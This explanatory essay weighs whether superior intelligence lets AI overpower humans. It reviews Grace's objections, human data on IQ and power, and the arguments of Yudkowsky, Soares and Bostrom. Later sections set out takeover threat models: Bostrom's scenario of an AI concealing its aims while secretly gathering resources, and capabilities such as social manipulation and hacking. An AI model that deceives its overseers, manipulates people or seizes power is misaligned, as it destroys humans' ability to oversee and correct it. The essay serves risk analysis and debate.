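# Whether superior intelligence is an overwhelming advantage in gaining power

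## The claim and Katja Grace's objection to it

Many arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could end human control of the future depend on the assumption that a party much more intelligent than its rivals will eventually hold more power than they do, even if it begins with very little. This assumption usually comes with the analogy that humans dominate other species because humans are cleverer, so machines cleverer than humans would come to dominate humans.

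Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, disputed this in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). "X-risk", or existential risk, covers human extinction and any drastic, lasting loss of human influence over the future. Grace granted that intelligence helps in getting power, but said that money and allies do too, and she knew of no reason why a lead in intelligence should make up for a shortage of everything else. If she is right, a brilliant machine that nobody trusts, pays or obeys might stay weak for a long time.

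### The third step of the case for AI risk

Grace reconstructs the case for existential risk in three steps before arguing against it. First, superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, meaning they push the world toward particular outcomes, if only because such systems are worth more to buyers. Second, the outcomes they push for will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe, since nobody knows how to write down human goals or how to reliably give a machine any chosen goal. Third, if most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems could take control of it from humans.

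The dispute about intelligence and power belongs to the third step, which assumes that AI systems have bad goals and concerns only whether they would defeat humans. Grace describes two ways they might. In the first, superhuman AI destroys humanity quickly because it is extraordinarily good at designing technology and at scheming. It might become that skilled through an "intelligence explosion", a cycle in which AI keeps improving itself, or it might need only a mild lead over humans, if some highly destructive ideas lie just beyond human reach. In the second, which relies most directly on the claim about intelligence and power, AI systems gradually gain control of the future because their far greater intelligence lets them accumulate money and influence faster than people do.

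### What the words have to mean

If "intelligence" means the ability to achieve one's goals, then a more intelligent party achieves its goals more fully than a less intelligent one, including when their goals conflict, and so has more power. This definition makes the claim true, but only by definition. The claim then gives no information about whether a machine that reasons superbly, in a data centre that somebody else owns, will gain control of anything.

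This definition is easy to slip into. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a 2024 wiki page with Grace as its primary author, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of the view that advanced AI threatens extinction, who says the danger comes from AI that "predicts correctly and steers successfully". That is a fair description of what to fear, but "competence" in this sense can't also explain how a machine wins, because one that successfully steers the world one way while humanity tries to steer it another has already won.

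Intelligence here means skill at reasoning, learning and planning, measured separately from what its owner achieves. The claim is worth arguing about only if intelligence can be measured in someone with no power, such as a prisoner who solves problems that none of the guards can. Power means the ability to bring about what one wants, including against opposition. An advantage is overwhelming if whoever has it eventually wins, whatever other resources their opponents start with.

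That last definition is very demanding, as it should be, because Grace is objecting to the strong claim that any difference in intelligence eventually outweighs any difference in other starting resources. One party kept down indefinitely by richer but less intelligent ones would refute that claim. The case for AI risk could still hold, because it requires only that the lead in intelligence AI systems actually gain outweighs the resources humans actually have. This claim is weaker, and much harder to settle by reasoning alone.

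The size of the lead matters for the same reason. Grace explains in a note that she uses "superhuman" to mean somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Her opponents are often thinking of a superintelligence, a system far beyond any human in nearly every cognitive domain. Someone could consistently doubt that the first kind of system would overpower humanity and still expect that the second would.

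### What else brings power

Grace names five things besides intelligence that help someone gain power: money, social standing, allies, evident trustworthiness and freedom from discrimination. AI systems are not guaranteed to have any of them. She responds to the assumption that intelligence would win out anyway by writing, "I don't know of reason to think that." She adds some evidence that cleverer people and species often fail to rule less clever ones, but her objection is mainly about the burden of proof. It identifies a missing premise without showing that the premise is false, so a good reason to believe the premise would answer her.

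Trustworthiness is the item on her list where AI systems look weakest. An employer choosing between a machine and a person with good software has to worry that the machine's values are slightly off. Nobody can yet check a machine's values well, so this worry puts the machine at a disadvantage even when its values are fine. Grace expects that where trust matters and the machine is only a little better, the job will often go to the person. She acknowledges that a large enough gain in performance would be worth the risk.

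She also sketches what the world might look like if the objection holds. In this world, many AI systems pursue various goals, but they don't own property, vote or get paid, and people treat them with suspicion. On balance, this keeps them from gaining much power. They are very persuasive, though, so there is a constant danger that people will hand them power because they are moved by claims that the AI systems are an oppressed minority. This is mainly prevented by people's general understanding that the systems want power for incredibly pointless ends.

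Standing, allies and the appearance of trustworthiness all depend on what other people believe, which a sufficiently clever speaker can change. So the items on the list, unlike height, depend partly on intelligence. How much this matters depends on how much money, trust or office a given amount of cleverness can get from people who are on their guard.

### Charlotte and David

Grace finds two separate theories inside the assumption, and she tells them apart with two imaginary rivals, Charlotte and David. (Her printed sentence turns David into "Bob" halfway through and puts his lead at the wrong date; what follows is the evident sense.)

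1. Charlotte has more overall control than David today, and for that reason she will tend to have a still greater share of control later.
2. Charlotte is more intelligent than David today, and for that reason she will have the greater share of control later, even though David starts with more of everything else.

Grace calls both theories questionable. They also favor opposite sides when the first superhuman systems arrive, because humans hold nearly all the property, offices and weapons at that point. If control leads to more control, the humans' advantage should grow over time. A forecast of gradual AI takeover needs the second theory to be true and strong enough to outweigh the first. Once AI systems held more power than humans, both theories would favor them, which may be why the two are easy to confuse.

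A simple model makes the second theory exact. It is an illustration only, and neither Grace nor her critics rely on it. Let David begin with K times Charlotte's resources, and let each side's resources grow at a constant continuous rate, *a* for Charlotte and *b* for David. After *t* years the ratio between them has shrunk from K to K divided by e^((a − b)t). Charlotte draws level when that ratio reaches 1, which happens after

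t = ln(K) / (a − b) years.

If she starts 1,000 times poorer than him and her wealth grows at 10% a year while his grows at 3%, she needs about 99 years to catch up. If hers grows at 100% a year, she needs about 7.

| Charlotte's growth rate (David's is 3%) | Starts 100 times poorer | Starts 1,000 times poorer | Starts 1,000,000 times poorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 461 years | 691 years | 1,382 years |
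| 10% | 66 years | 99 years | 197 years |
| 100% | 4.7 years | 7.1 years | 14.2 years |

The time Charlotte needs to catch up is proportional to the logarithm of her starting handicap, so making her a thousand times poorer again would only double it. The gap between the growth rates matters far more. The best argument for the second theory is that, under steady compound growth, any lasting lead in the growth rate eventually overcomes any head start. After catching up, Charlotte would still need another 66 years at 10% growth, or nearly 5 years at 100%, to hold 99% of the total.

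The model can also represent the first theory. With equal growth rates the two shares never change, so having more doesn't lead to a larger share. For control to lead to more control, the growth rate must rise with the size of the holdings, as it does for an investor rich enough to get investments that small savers can't. If David's rate rises enough, Charlotte never catches up with him.

All this assumes that intelligence raises Charlotte's growth rate and continues to do so, which might not hold in a real contest. Doubling her wealth once would only reduce a thousandfold gap to a five-hundredfold one. Grace suspects that machines could do much better than humans at many tasks, but she points out that people already get most of the available value from some tasks, where extra intelligence would soon stop helping.

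Charlotte also has to keep what she earns. Grace thinks it quite plausible that AI systems will receive no wages, since they don't need them to do the work people trained them to do, and that the proceeds will go to their human owners. A system that writes advertisements would then get none of the fee. At most, it could gain whatever influence it managed to slip into the copy on its own behalf.

The model also assumes that David never confiscates Charlotte's wealth, taxes her, switches her off or copies her, even though in the 99-year case he is still about 32 times richer than she is at the halfway point. Grace argues that the fair comparison is between AI agents and people who have the latest AI tools. For example, an AI agent that made pictures would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022 with an image generator. If David buys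 similar tools and raises his own growth from 3% to 9%, Charlotte takes 691 years to catch up with him instead of 99.

In the model, Charlotte can win only by growing richer than David. This omits a possibility that favours her, since on the rapid route a poor but inventive party could win by destroying what the rich one has. Arguments of that kind depend on whether a party can gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. Growth rates have little bearing on such arguments.

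### Grace's conclusion, and her views since 2022

Despite the gaps she lists, Grace guesses at the end of her post that enough of the uncertainties might resolve in the dangerous direction to make existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern". She made this guess before carefully reviewing other people's arguments, and she does not see how anyone would come to think the risk overwhelmingly likely to materialize. She argues that AI systems without rights and positions would not gain power rapidly, but that they might eventually take it as they grew more capable, if nothing else changed. Much of her objection is therefore about pace, which matters because people can do more about a grab for power if they have decades to notice it than if they have a few years.

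In a 2023 interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she said that since writing the post she had come to frame the problem in terms of cognitive labour, meaning thinking work from any source, and how much of it goes toward which goals. If more of it goes toward one outcome than toward a rival outcome, the first will probably happen. She reached this view by "tentatively ignoring all the other resources one might spend on things", the same resources her 2022 objection had emphasized. The new framing still offers reasons for calm, since misaligned systems that must do useful work for humans to keep running can't devote most of their thinking to taking over. She said her counterarguments were not decisive and recalled once putting the chance of the world's destruction at about 19%, a figure she thought she might since have raised.

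AI Impacts nevertheless kept the old objection in its 2024 pages. One reply to the main argument in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, from August, is that there are many forms of power and an advantage in competence may not trump the others in time. The wiki page on that argument, last changed in September, repeats the 2022 wording almost exactly. It adds that whether the argument succeeds is a quantitative question that depends on how much badly motivated AI there is and how much smarter it is than everyone else.

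In 2026 Grace wrote mainly in support of the case for AI risk. On 25 April Grace (2026), in *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys*, argued that the danger comes from several changes happening together. Cognitive labour becomes vast and cheap, control of it can become far more unequal than when each brain belonged to one person, and much of it goes to new agents whose values nobody knows. She doubts that any one of these changes alone would threaten extinction. Two days later Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, went further, writing that if powerful AI agents have their own agendas, "those agendas will win out", whether in one crushing step or in a trillion small, familiar ways. The small ways are earning wages, investing, making alliances and persuading voters. In May Grace (2026), in *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes*, recommended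 a podcast by the NPR journalist Ben Bradford that presents her case for the risk.

None of these pieces withdraws the 2022 argument, and the two positions are compatible because they start from different premises. In 2022 the question was whether a lead in intelligence would outweigh deficits in money, standing and trust. The agents in the April 2026 essay do everything better than humans, including political strategy and persuasion, so they have the skills people use to acquire money, standing and trust. Grace finds it implausible that people could be unemployable and still compete in politics. This is reasonable as a claim about skill, but it leaves part of her earlier objection unanswered. Being better at a task normally implies doing it better with the same means, and an agent legally barred from owning property or signing contracts lacks some of the means humans have.

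## What people, species and societies show

In 2022 Grace also listed cases in which the cleverer party does not end up in charge. Elephants do not rule gnats, and do not obviously have more control over the environment than gnats do. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives are only slightly smarter than average. Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2% on intelligence tests, is not a major force in the world. She adds that many people who become hugely successful through cleverness do so by displaying it, as comedians and songwriters do, while scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make choices about the world, less often get rich and famous. She allows that this may be an accident of which fields have a few big winners.

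The elephant and Mensa examples are weak evidence. Mensa's members are people who test well and choose to join a club, and the club doesn't seek power, so its lack of power doesn't show that intelligent people fail when they do seek it. Elephants and gnats hardly compete for anything. A better test is competition for something many people want, such as money, office or the top job in a company. The evidence there is good, mainly because the Nordic armies tested most young men for decades and researchers can link the scores to what the men did later.

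### Money, office and the top job

Grace's income figure matches a study of 7,403 Americans whom interviewers had followed since 1979. Zagorsky (2007), in *Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich?*, found that each extra IQ point raised income by $234 to $616 a year, other things equal. The press release, Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007), puts the lower figure at $202, and thirty points at the release's rates come to about $6,000 to $18,500. The correlation between IQ and income was 0.30, according to a chart from the study that the textbook publisher Macmillan reprinted. (A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relation, and 1 means a perfect one.)

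Zagorsky also found no strong relation between IQ and total wealth, which supports Grace's argument better than the figure she used. People with higher IQs, like Charlotte, earned more each year but were not much wealthier, perhaps because they saved less. But a sample of 7,403 ordinary middle-aged people contains hardly anyone with much power.

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) matched the conscription test scores of 59,000 Swedish men to their later wages. Ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at 1 standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of about 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. Fortune (2023) quotes the researchers' view that family resources or luck are more likely than ability to explain extreme success.

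The plateau does not appear in Finland. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) ran the same comparison on more than 300,000 Finnish men, again using earnings at ages 35 to 45, and found that the curve got steeper toward the top. Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Terviö followed with a fuller study in 2024, covering over 350,000 men each in Finland and Norway. According to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the top 1% of earners in both countries scored about 1 standard deviation above median earners, and almost none of them had the lowest scores.

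Terviö could not explain the difference from Sweden. He suggested that the countries might separate wages from capital income differently, or that future high earners in Sweden might have taken the test less seriously. Sweden looks like the case that needs a special explanation, because the results from Finland and Norway are roughly what a steady effect of intelligence would produce. If ability and earnings both followed bell curves with a constant correlation, average ability would rise more steeply across the top earnings percentiles, because neighboring percentiles are further apart in earnings there.

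*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2016) links Swedish records on some 200,000 political candidates, about 50,000 of whom won a seat between 1982 and 2010, to the men's conscription scores. Candidates who lost scored slightly above the population mean, winners scored higher, and mayors scored higher still, at almost two-thirds of a standard deviation above the mean (an IQ of about 110). Members of parliament scored about the same as mayors, while doctors, lawyers and academic social scientists all scored higher. Grace calls this kind of pattern a slightly shifted curve, Dal Bó and colleagues call it strong positive selection, and both descriptions fit a gap of ten IQ points.

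Family background does not account for most of the gap, since the politicians' lead over their own siblings was 73% as large as their lead over the population. They also had an advantage of about the same size in leadership, which army psychologists rated in an interview. For mayors, the leadership advantage was 0.7 of a standard deviation. The leadership and intelligence scores aren't fully independent, because the psychologists saw each man's intelligence score before the interview and rated leadership only for men who had scored in the middle band or higher.

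Business shows a similar pattern. *Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, used Swedish army test scores for 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom ran companies. The median chief executive of a large firm was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, an IQ of about 114. Army psychologists' ratings of personality predicted who became a chief executive better than intelligence did. For every large-firm chief executive, there were more than 100 managers who had a better combination of intelligence, personality and height than the median large-firm chief executive but did not get such a job in the seven years studied. The three traits together explained only about a tenth of chief executives' extra pay.

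Some of those men may not have wanted the job. Science Norway reports that Knüpfer and his colleagues raised this possibility, since a clever person may decide the pressure and uncertainty aren't worth the money. This matters for the comparison with AI, because the worry is about systems that do want power, or at least want things power would get them.

*Intelligence and Leadership*, a 2004 meta-analysis by Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies, pooled 151 samples from a wider range of settings and estimated a correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership. The figures for the Swedish chief executives are consistent with a correlation of about that size. Their median pay was in the top 0.1% of incomes, about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean on a bell curve, and their median ability was about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean. Dividing the ability figure by the pay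 figure gives 0.31.

### How much a correlation of 0.3 can hide

The fact that the smartest people do not rule is nearly useless as evidence that intelligence matters little for power, since it would be true even if intelligence mattered enormously. Barak and Edelman make an argument of this kind in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, where they use the Swedish comparison of professions against the fear that AI will win by brilliant long-range strategy.

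Suppose we rank 300 million people by power and place them on a bell curve, as IQ tests do with scores. About 9,500 people will stand 4 standard deviations or more above the mean. If power and intelligence have a correlation *r*, the expected IQ of someone at exactly that height is

100 + 15 × 4 × *r*.

| Correlation | Expected IQ, 4 standard deviations up in power | People with a higher IQ | Chance of getting that far with an IQ of 160 | Chance with an IQ of 100 |
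|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 118 | 35 million | 1 in 600 | 1 in 73,000 |
| 0.5 | 130 | 7 million | 1 in 96 | 1 in 520,000 |
| 0.8 | 148 | 200,000 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 76 billion |

If intelligence and power had a correlation of 0.8, intelligence would far outweigh everything else that affects power, yet about 200,000 people would still be cleverer than a typical member of the elite. Most of that country's geniuses would not be in charge, because many more people are just below the extreme of intelligence than at it, and some of them have luck, charm or family wealth.

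The first row is the realistic one. In it, someone with an IQ of 160 is about 120 times as likely to reach the top group as someone of average intelligence, but still has only a 1 in 600 chance of getting there. That advantage is huge but nowhere near overwhelming. The exact odds depend on bell curves holding far out in the tails, and nobody has checked that for power.

### Whether people differ too little for this to matter

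A believer in the strong claim can accept all of this but call it irrelevant, because humans have nearly the same brains and the difference between a dull person and a genius may be tiny compared with that between a genius and a superintelligence. A correlation measured in a group with little variation in intelligence will understate what intelligence can do, just as height would seem unimportant in basketball if all the players' heights were within an inch of each other.

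The same bell-curve model can put a number on this. At a correlation of 0.3, each standard deviation of intelligence adds 0.3 standard deviations of power, and everything else contributes a spread of about 0.95. Now make intelligence vary *k* times as widely and leave the rest alone. The correlation becomes

0.3*k* / √((0.3*k*)² + 0.91),

which is 0.69 when *k* is 3 and 0.95 when *k* is 10. So weak human correlations are compatible with intelligence deciding nearly everything among minds that differ enough.

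At the rate seen in humans, someone average in every other respect would need to be 13 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence to expect to be 4 above it in power. This corresponds to a nominal IQ of about 300, a score with no meaning on any real test. The calculation also assumes that each further step in intelligence adds as much as the last, and the Swedish and Finnish studies have conflicting results on whether this holds even among ordinary top earners.

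Grace anticipated the objection and answered it with chess. Players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts the score. A player with a 400-point lead can expect about ten points for every one the opponent gets. She puts the gap between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 points, and the gap between amateur play and random moves at 400 to 2,800, a range she took from guesses on a chess forum. If those are about right, human players are spread out along the scale. She adds that machines reached amateur level in the 1950s and champion level only in 1997, so programmers took roughly four decades to cross the human range.

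This is a decent reply to the claim that humans are practically identical in what they can do, since a 2,000-point rating lead corresponds to odds of 100,000 to 1. But the forum guesses are so imprecise that the human range could be five times as large as the gap below it, or smaller than that gap. Chess ratings also reflect years of practice as well as talent, so a wide spread in ratings doesn't imply an equally wide spread in general intelligence.

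The larger problem is that Grace compares human players with random play, while the objection is about how much better than humans a player could be. She says she doesn't know how high ratings must go before play is perfect. Chess engines now play far better than the best humans, so at least in chess, there was a good deal of room for improvement. The restricted-range objection therefore still holds, but it only removes evidence against the strong claim. Someone who says that human data can't tell us about superintelligence also can't use that data to show that superintelligence would win.

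### Knowledge that nobody invented alone

Grace thinks the analogy with human dominance over other species is wrong about what caused that dominance, even though the difference in intelligence is larger than any between people. She imagines a Stone Age genius called Alice and a man of ordinary intelligence called Bob, who lives in the United States today. Fetching water could take up Alice's whole day, whereas Bob can easily buy imported drinks, furniture, electronics and information. Most of what Bob enjoys came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, saved up and passed on. Bob can also use banks, instant messages and the internet to coordinate with strangers, whereas the most coordination Alice experienced might be an occasional meeting of several tribes.

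Grace names Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) as the standard reference on this subject, though she says she hasn't read it. Henrich argues that humans owe their success more to cultural learning, which means copying skills and gradually improving them over generations, than to individual brainpower. He cites, among other examples, European explorers who starved or fell ill in places where local people had lived for centuries. Though not stupid, the explorers did not know which plants to eat or how to prepare them, and they could not work it out in time.

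David Chapman writes in his online book *Better without AI* that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. He says the technologies that changed this began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution rather than a rise in innate intelligence. He adds that greater innate intelligence almost certainly didn't cause the Industrial Revolution.

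Chapman is surely right about the Industrial Revolution, but the first claim goes too far. Long before farming, people used fire, hunted animals much bigger than themselves and settled most of the world's continents, while chimpanzees stayed in Africa. Chimpanzees have had just as long to build up a culture like ours and have not. Something about human minds made that accumulation possible, even if the results took ages to show. Grace suggests that the important differences between humans and other apes might include ones that help with communication. If so, the chimpanzee comparison shows that a mental difference can matter enormously once it lets a species accumulate knowledge, but not that a further increase in intelligence would have a similar effect when that knowledge already exists and everyone can use it.

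Garett Jones found a similar contrast between individuals and groups in economic data. In *Hive Mind* (2015) he argues that a nation's average test score correlates with its prosperity much more strongly than a person's score does with their pay, and he suggests that people in higher-scoring groups save more, cooperate better and raise each other's output. Critics object that many of the national averages come from small or unrepresentative samples, and that part of the correlation arises because prosperity raises scores through schooling, nutrition and health. The pattern fits the idea that the benefits of intelligence come mainly through other people, but it's poor evidence of how large those benefits are.

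Terviö cites Finnish research in which about 7% of men with the highest visuospatial scores became inventors, compared with fewer than 1% of men below the median. These inventors added to the technology that others, including those with far more power, can buy and use.

### What cultural accumulation means for AI

The first consequence is that being slightly smarter than people would not let a lone machine match what large groups of people can invent. Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, which took a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century, worked on it. She says that expecting a system somewhat smarter than one person to produce better weapons than that project did is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand. A system twice as smart as any human could earn a larger share of existing technology, but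 it would not get technology twice as good.

She makes an exception for work that depends on the best single mind. If the hardest mathematics problem any human can solve is a level 9, then humanity as a whole can't solve a level 10, and the first machine to solve one has surpassed all of society by being only slightly better than the best human. So the factor of a hundred thousand applies to bombs and factories much more than to proofs. A plan for taking power could involve both kinds of work, and the slower kind would limit how fast the plan could proceed.

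The same argument could favor AI systems if there are many of them. If human power comes from absorbing what others have learned and coordinating with them, it matters who does both better, and Grace's best guess is that AI systems will easily beat people at both. She concedes that her correction may then make little difference to the conclusion about risk. She has doubts about knowledge that isn't written down. People learn by copying habits and working alongside others, and a factory embodies knowledge that even its owner may be unable to state. She thinks AI systems could probably pick this up too, if people gave them the same opportunities as humans.

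Good coordination among AI systems also has to be directed against humans before it threatens them. A modern soldier carries far more powerful weapons than ancient soldiers did, but can't take over a country alone because other soldiers have the same weapons. Plotters have to recruit others without being caught, and coups often fail at that stage. AI systems that are copies of one another might find recruiting easier, but they would still have to hide it from the people and other AI systems watching them.

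Grace gives rough bounds on how much AI thinking a takeover would need. She writes that all AI systems together probably couldn't take over the world if they were slightly more capable than von Neumann, but probably could if they were as capable as a million present-day human civilizations.

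## The case that a large enough lead is decisive

Evidence about people can't show what a mind far outside the human range would achieve, so the case that such a mind would win needs a different basis. The usual argument has five premises.

1. Intelligence gave humans their power over other species. Yudkowsky argued this in 2007, and it opens *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, in a chapter called "Humanity's Special Power".
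2. It is possible to be far more intelligent than humans are. Yudkowsky and Soares take this up in the same chapter.
3. AI can become that intelligent, and it will also think faster than people and copy itself. Both they and Bostrom expect this.
4. A lead of that size yields technologies and strategies that opponents can't foresee. Bostrom develops this at length in *Superintelligence* (2014).
5. Nothing that humanity starts with makes up for such a lead. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this in their sixth chapter, "We'd Lose".

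Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes make the argument look shorter than it is. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that they need only assume AI will keep getting better at "predicting and steering the world" until it surpasses humans. This again counts success as part of intelligence. To be informative, the argument has to start from skill at reasoning and use premises 4 and 5 to show that this skill leads to power.

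### 1. Intelligence gave humans their power

*The Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky's 2007 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, describes the world five million years ago. Predators and prey had been through countless arms races with no final winner. Human ancestors had no claws, armor or venom, their fingers were too weak to cut stone, and their bodies could not get hot enough to melt metal. Anyone judging them by their bodies would have thought it absurd that their descendants would fly across continents or manipulate DNA.

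He uses the story against the sort of list Grace later made. When people ask where an AI would get money, he answers that the first humans didn't find dollar bills in the forest. People invented money and guns, and charisma comes from the brain. So for the species as a whole, the supposed rivals of intelligence are mostly products of it.

Accumulated culture explains much of this better than individual cleverness does. Inventing money is also different from acquiring it. An AI arrives in a world where people already own the money and the guns, have laws to protect their property, and can switch the AI off. No other species had comparable control over human ancestors or the resources they needed.

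Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a small mental difference can have enormous effects. Human brains are three or four times larger than chimpanzee brains but have the same main parts, with no extra module for engineering. They compare this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces slightly fewer than one new neutron on average and runs away if it produces slightly more than one. They admit that nobody knows which change mattered in humans. It may have been the ability to communicate. In that case, AI may have no similar jump ahead, because it has had access to language and science from the start.

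### 2. There is a lot of room above the human level

One reason to think minds could be better than ours is that evolution is a poor way to design things. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, also from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that natural selection can build complex things only through small changes that each help at the time. In giraffes, this has produced a fifteen-foot nerve that runs from the throat down the neck, around the main artery and back up to the brain. Engineers have built aircraft that carry ten thousand times as much as any bird, and transistors that switch tens of millions of times faster than neurons. Evolution built the human brain the same way it built everything else, so it would be a strange coincidence if the human mind were the best one possible.

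Some researchers nevertheless suspect that people are fairly close to a ceiling. The economics writer Noah Smith discusses several of them in a 2026 post in his newsletter, Noahpinion. François Chollet, who designs tests of AI's abilities, compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, which matters less as the ball gets closer to a perfect sphere. He grants that machines will have more speed and memory, but says people can get most of that from external tools. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that in many fields the remaining errors come from chance, so no amount of intelligence would remove them. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events.

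Grace makes a similar point about chaotic systems such as the weather, where tiny measurement errors grow until they ruin the forecast. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely adds only ten days of useful prediction. People may be chaotic too, in which case a plan for taking power that depends on their reactions months ahead would fail however clever the planner was. A fast thinker could partly get around this by watching what happened and revising the plan.

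*Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* points to a physical limit on intelligence. It equates the human range of about 90 IQ points with a roughly hundredfold difference in effective training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a system. At that rate, each tenfold increase adds 45 points, so an IQ of 3,000 would need about 64 tenfold increases, which may be out of reach even for a civilization using all the energy of its star. But on the human trend, someone average in every other way would need a nominal IQ of only about 300 to expect a place among the most powerful, which would take about 28,000 times as much compute as an average mind. These scores are only nominal, but they show that a very large lead is compatible with sharply diminishing returns.

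Grace herself guesses that there is a lot of headroom. She also notes that a competition differs from fork design because being better than the opponent continues to help. Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, who replied to her in 2022, say the case for risk doesn't require most tasks to have headroom. They find it very clear that taking over the world has headroom, and that some economically valuable tasks do too, which will encourage people to build very powerful AI. They are right that a list of tasks without headroom doesn't refute their argument. But they treat headroom at taking over the world as obvious, when it is most of what the two sides disagree about.

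The clearest evidence so far that there is room above human ability comes from mathematics. Smith reports that in 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for 87 years. Terence Tao, whom Smith calls the greatest living human mathematician, used AI to help him understand the solution. Around the same time, AI solved an important open question in quantum cryptography. Smith also writes that Erdős problems, the many questions left behind by the mathematician Paul Erdős, are now almost easy for the best models. Measured by the hardest problems each can solve, AI has overtaken all of humanity in parts of mathematics.

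Success of this kind may not carry over to other fields. Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes, argues that mathematics and coding suit AI because their problems are relatively smooth and their answers are easy to check. He thinks most of what matters comes from the behavior of complex systems, where a better reasoner soon runs out of known facts and has to observe the world to get more.

A computer can check a proof line by line, but there is no comparable check for a plan to gain power, so AI's success in mathematics is only weak evidence of how far it could surpass people in politics or war. Smith also observes that daily life, employment and productivity have changed surprisingly little. This suggests that superhuman skill in one field brings influence elsewhere slowly, if at all, though it doesn't test whether AI systems could take power if they tried.

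### 3. AI can get there, with speed and copying added

Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that, on existing hardware, a superintelligence could think at least 10,000 times faster than a human. At that speed, it could do more than a year of human thinking in an hour. They also expect AI systems to build smarter ones, which would then build even smarter ones.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from the research organization Forethought, examines this feedback loop. Improving software gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas, so the loop speeds up only if progress outpaces the growing difficulty. Forethought finds that it probably does. If so, the first systems able to fully automate AI development could create far more advanced ones within months, even without more computing power. The main obstacles are limited computing power, which restricts how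 many experiments can run at once, and the time it takes to train each new generation.

A small change in the rate of improvement greatly affects the outcome. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes a year. If each doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, an infinite series of doublings would finish within five years. If each takes 10% longer than the last, the tenth alone takes more than two years. No real system could double forever, but the example illustrates Grace's objection that we can conclude little from finding a feedback loop until someone has measured its speed. Technology has long helped to improve technology without causing an explosion.

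Grace also objects that AI agents will face people who have AI tools. She sees three advantages an agent might keep. Developers might be unable to build an equivalent tool without creating an agent. An agent can fit every step of a task to the final goal, whereas a tool handles only its own part. And an ability inside one's own mind is quicker to use than a separate device. She thinks this speed matters mainly for small, frequent tasks. Someone good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries but won't make much better large financial decisions, because anyone would use a calculator for those.

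In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare augmented humans to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to race against the Model T. This is a good reply to people who put their hopes in brain implants, since screens already deliver information about as fast as people can absorb it. It is a weaker reply to Grace, who allows humans to think more slowly than the machine as long as they have other machines to think for them and enough time to make the important decisions. Her argument fails if those decisions have to be made too quickly for people, or if the other machines can't be trusted.

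### 4. The lead yields technologies and strategies nobody can foresee

Bostrom describes how an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that permits world domination. He names six "cognitive superpowers" that could help it do so, which Holden Karnofsky paraphrases in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on Cold Takes.

| Superpower | What it would let an AI do |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Research better AI and make itself more capable |
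| Strategizing | Plan far ahead and overcome intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Persuade people to support it or give it access |
| Hacking | Break into computers and use what they control |
| Technology research | Invent new tools, including weapons |
| Economic productivity | Earn money to buy hardware, services and influence |

His takeover scenario has four stages. At first, human researchers do most of the work of improving the AI. Then the AI becomes better at this than they are, improves itself rapidly and acquires the other superpowers. Next it prepares in secret, hiding its aims and cooperating with people while it gathers what its plan needs. Once it is strong enough to do without secrecy, it acts openly and nobody can stop it.

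The superpowers would supply most of what Grace says AI may lack. Productivity brings money, and social manipulation brings allies and the appearance of trustworthiness. But Bostrom credits a system with a superpower only if it excels at the relevant task, so an AI with the social manipulation superpower is persuasive by definition. The list describes abilities that would be enough for a takeover, but it doesn't establish that a machine that reasons extremely well would have all of them.

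Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know which technologies a superintelligence would use, just as a scientist in 1850 could not have guessed most of the next century's inventions. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they say it is easier to predict that its technology would run close to physical limits. Their best example is a 1959 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the information in the world's books could fit in a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide. Computing has since moved a long way in that direction, but more than sixty years later, commercial memory cards still don't store data that densely. Knowing the limit therefore helps little in predicting how long it will take to reach it.

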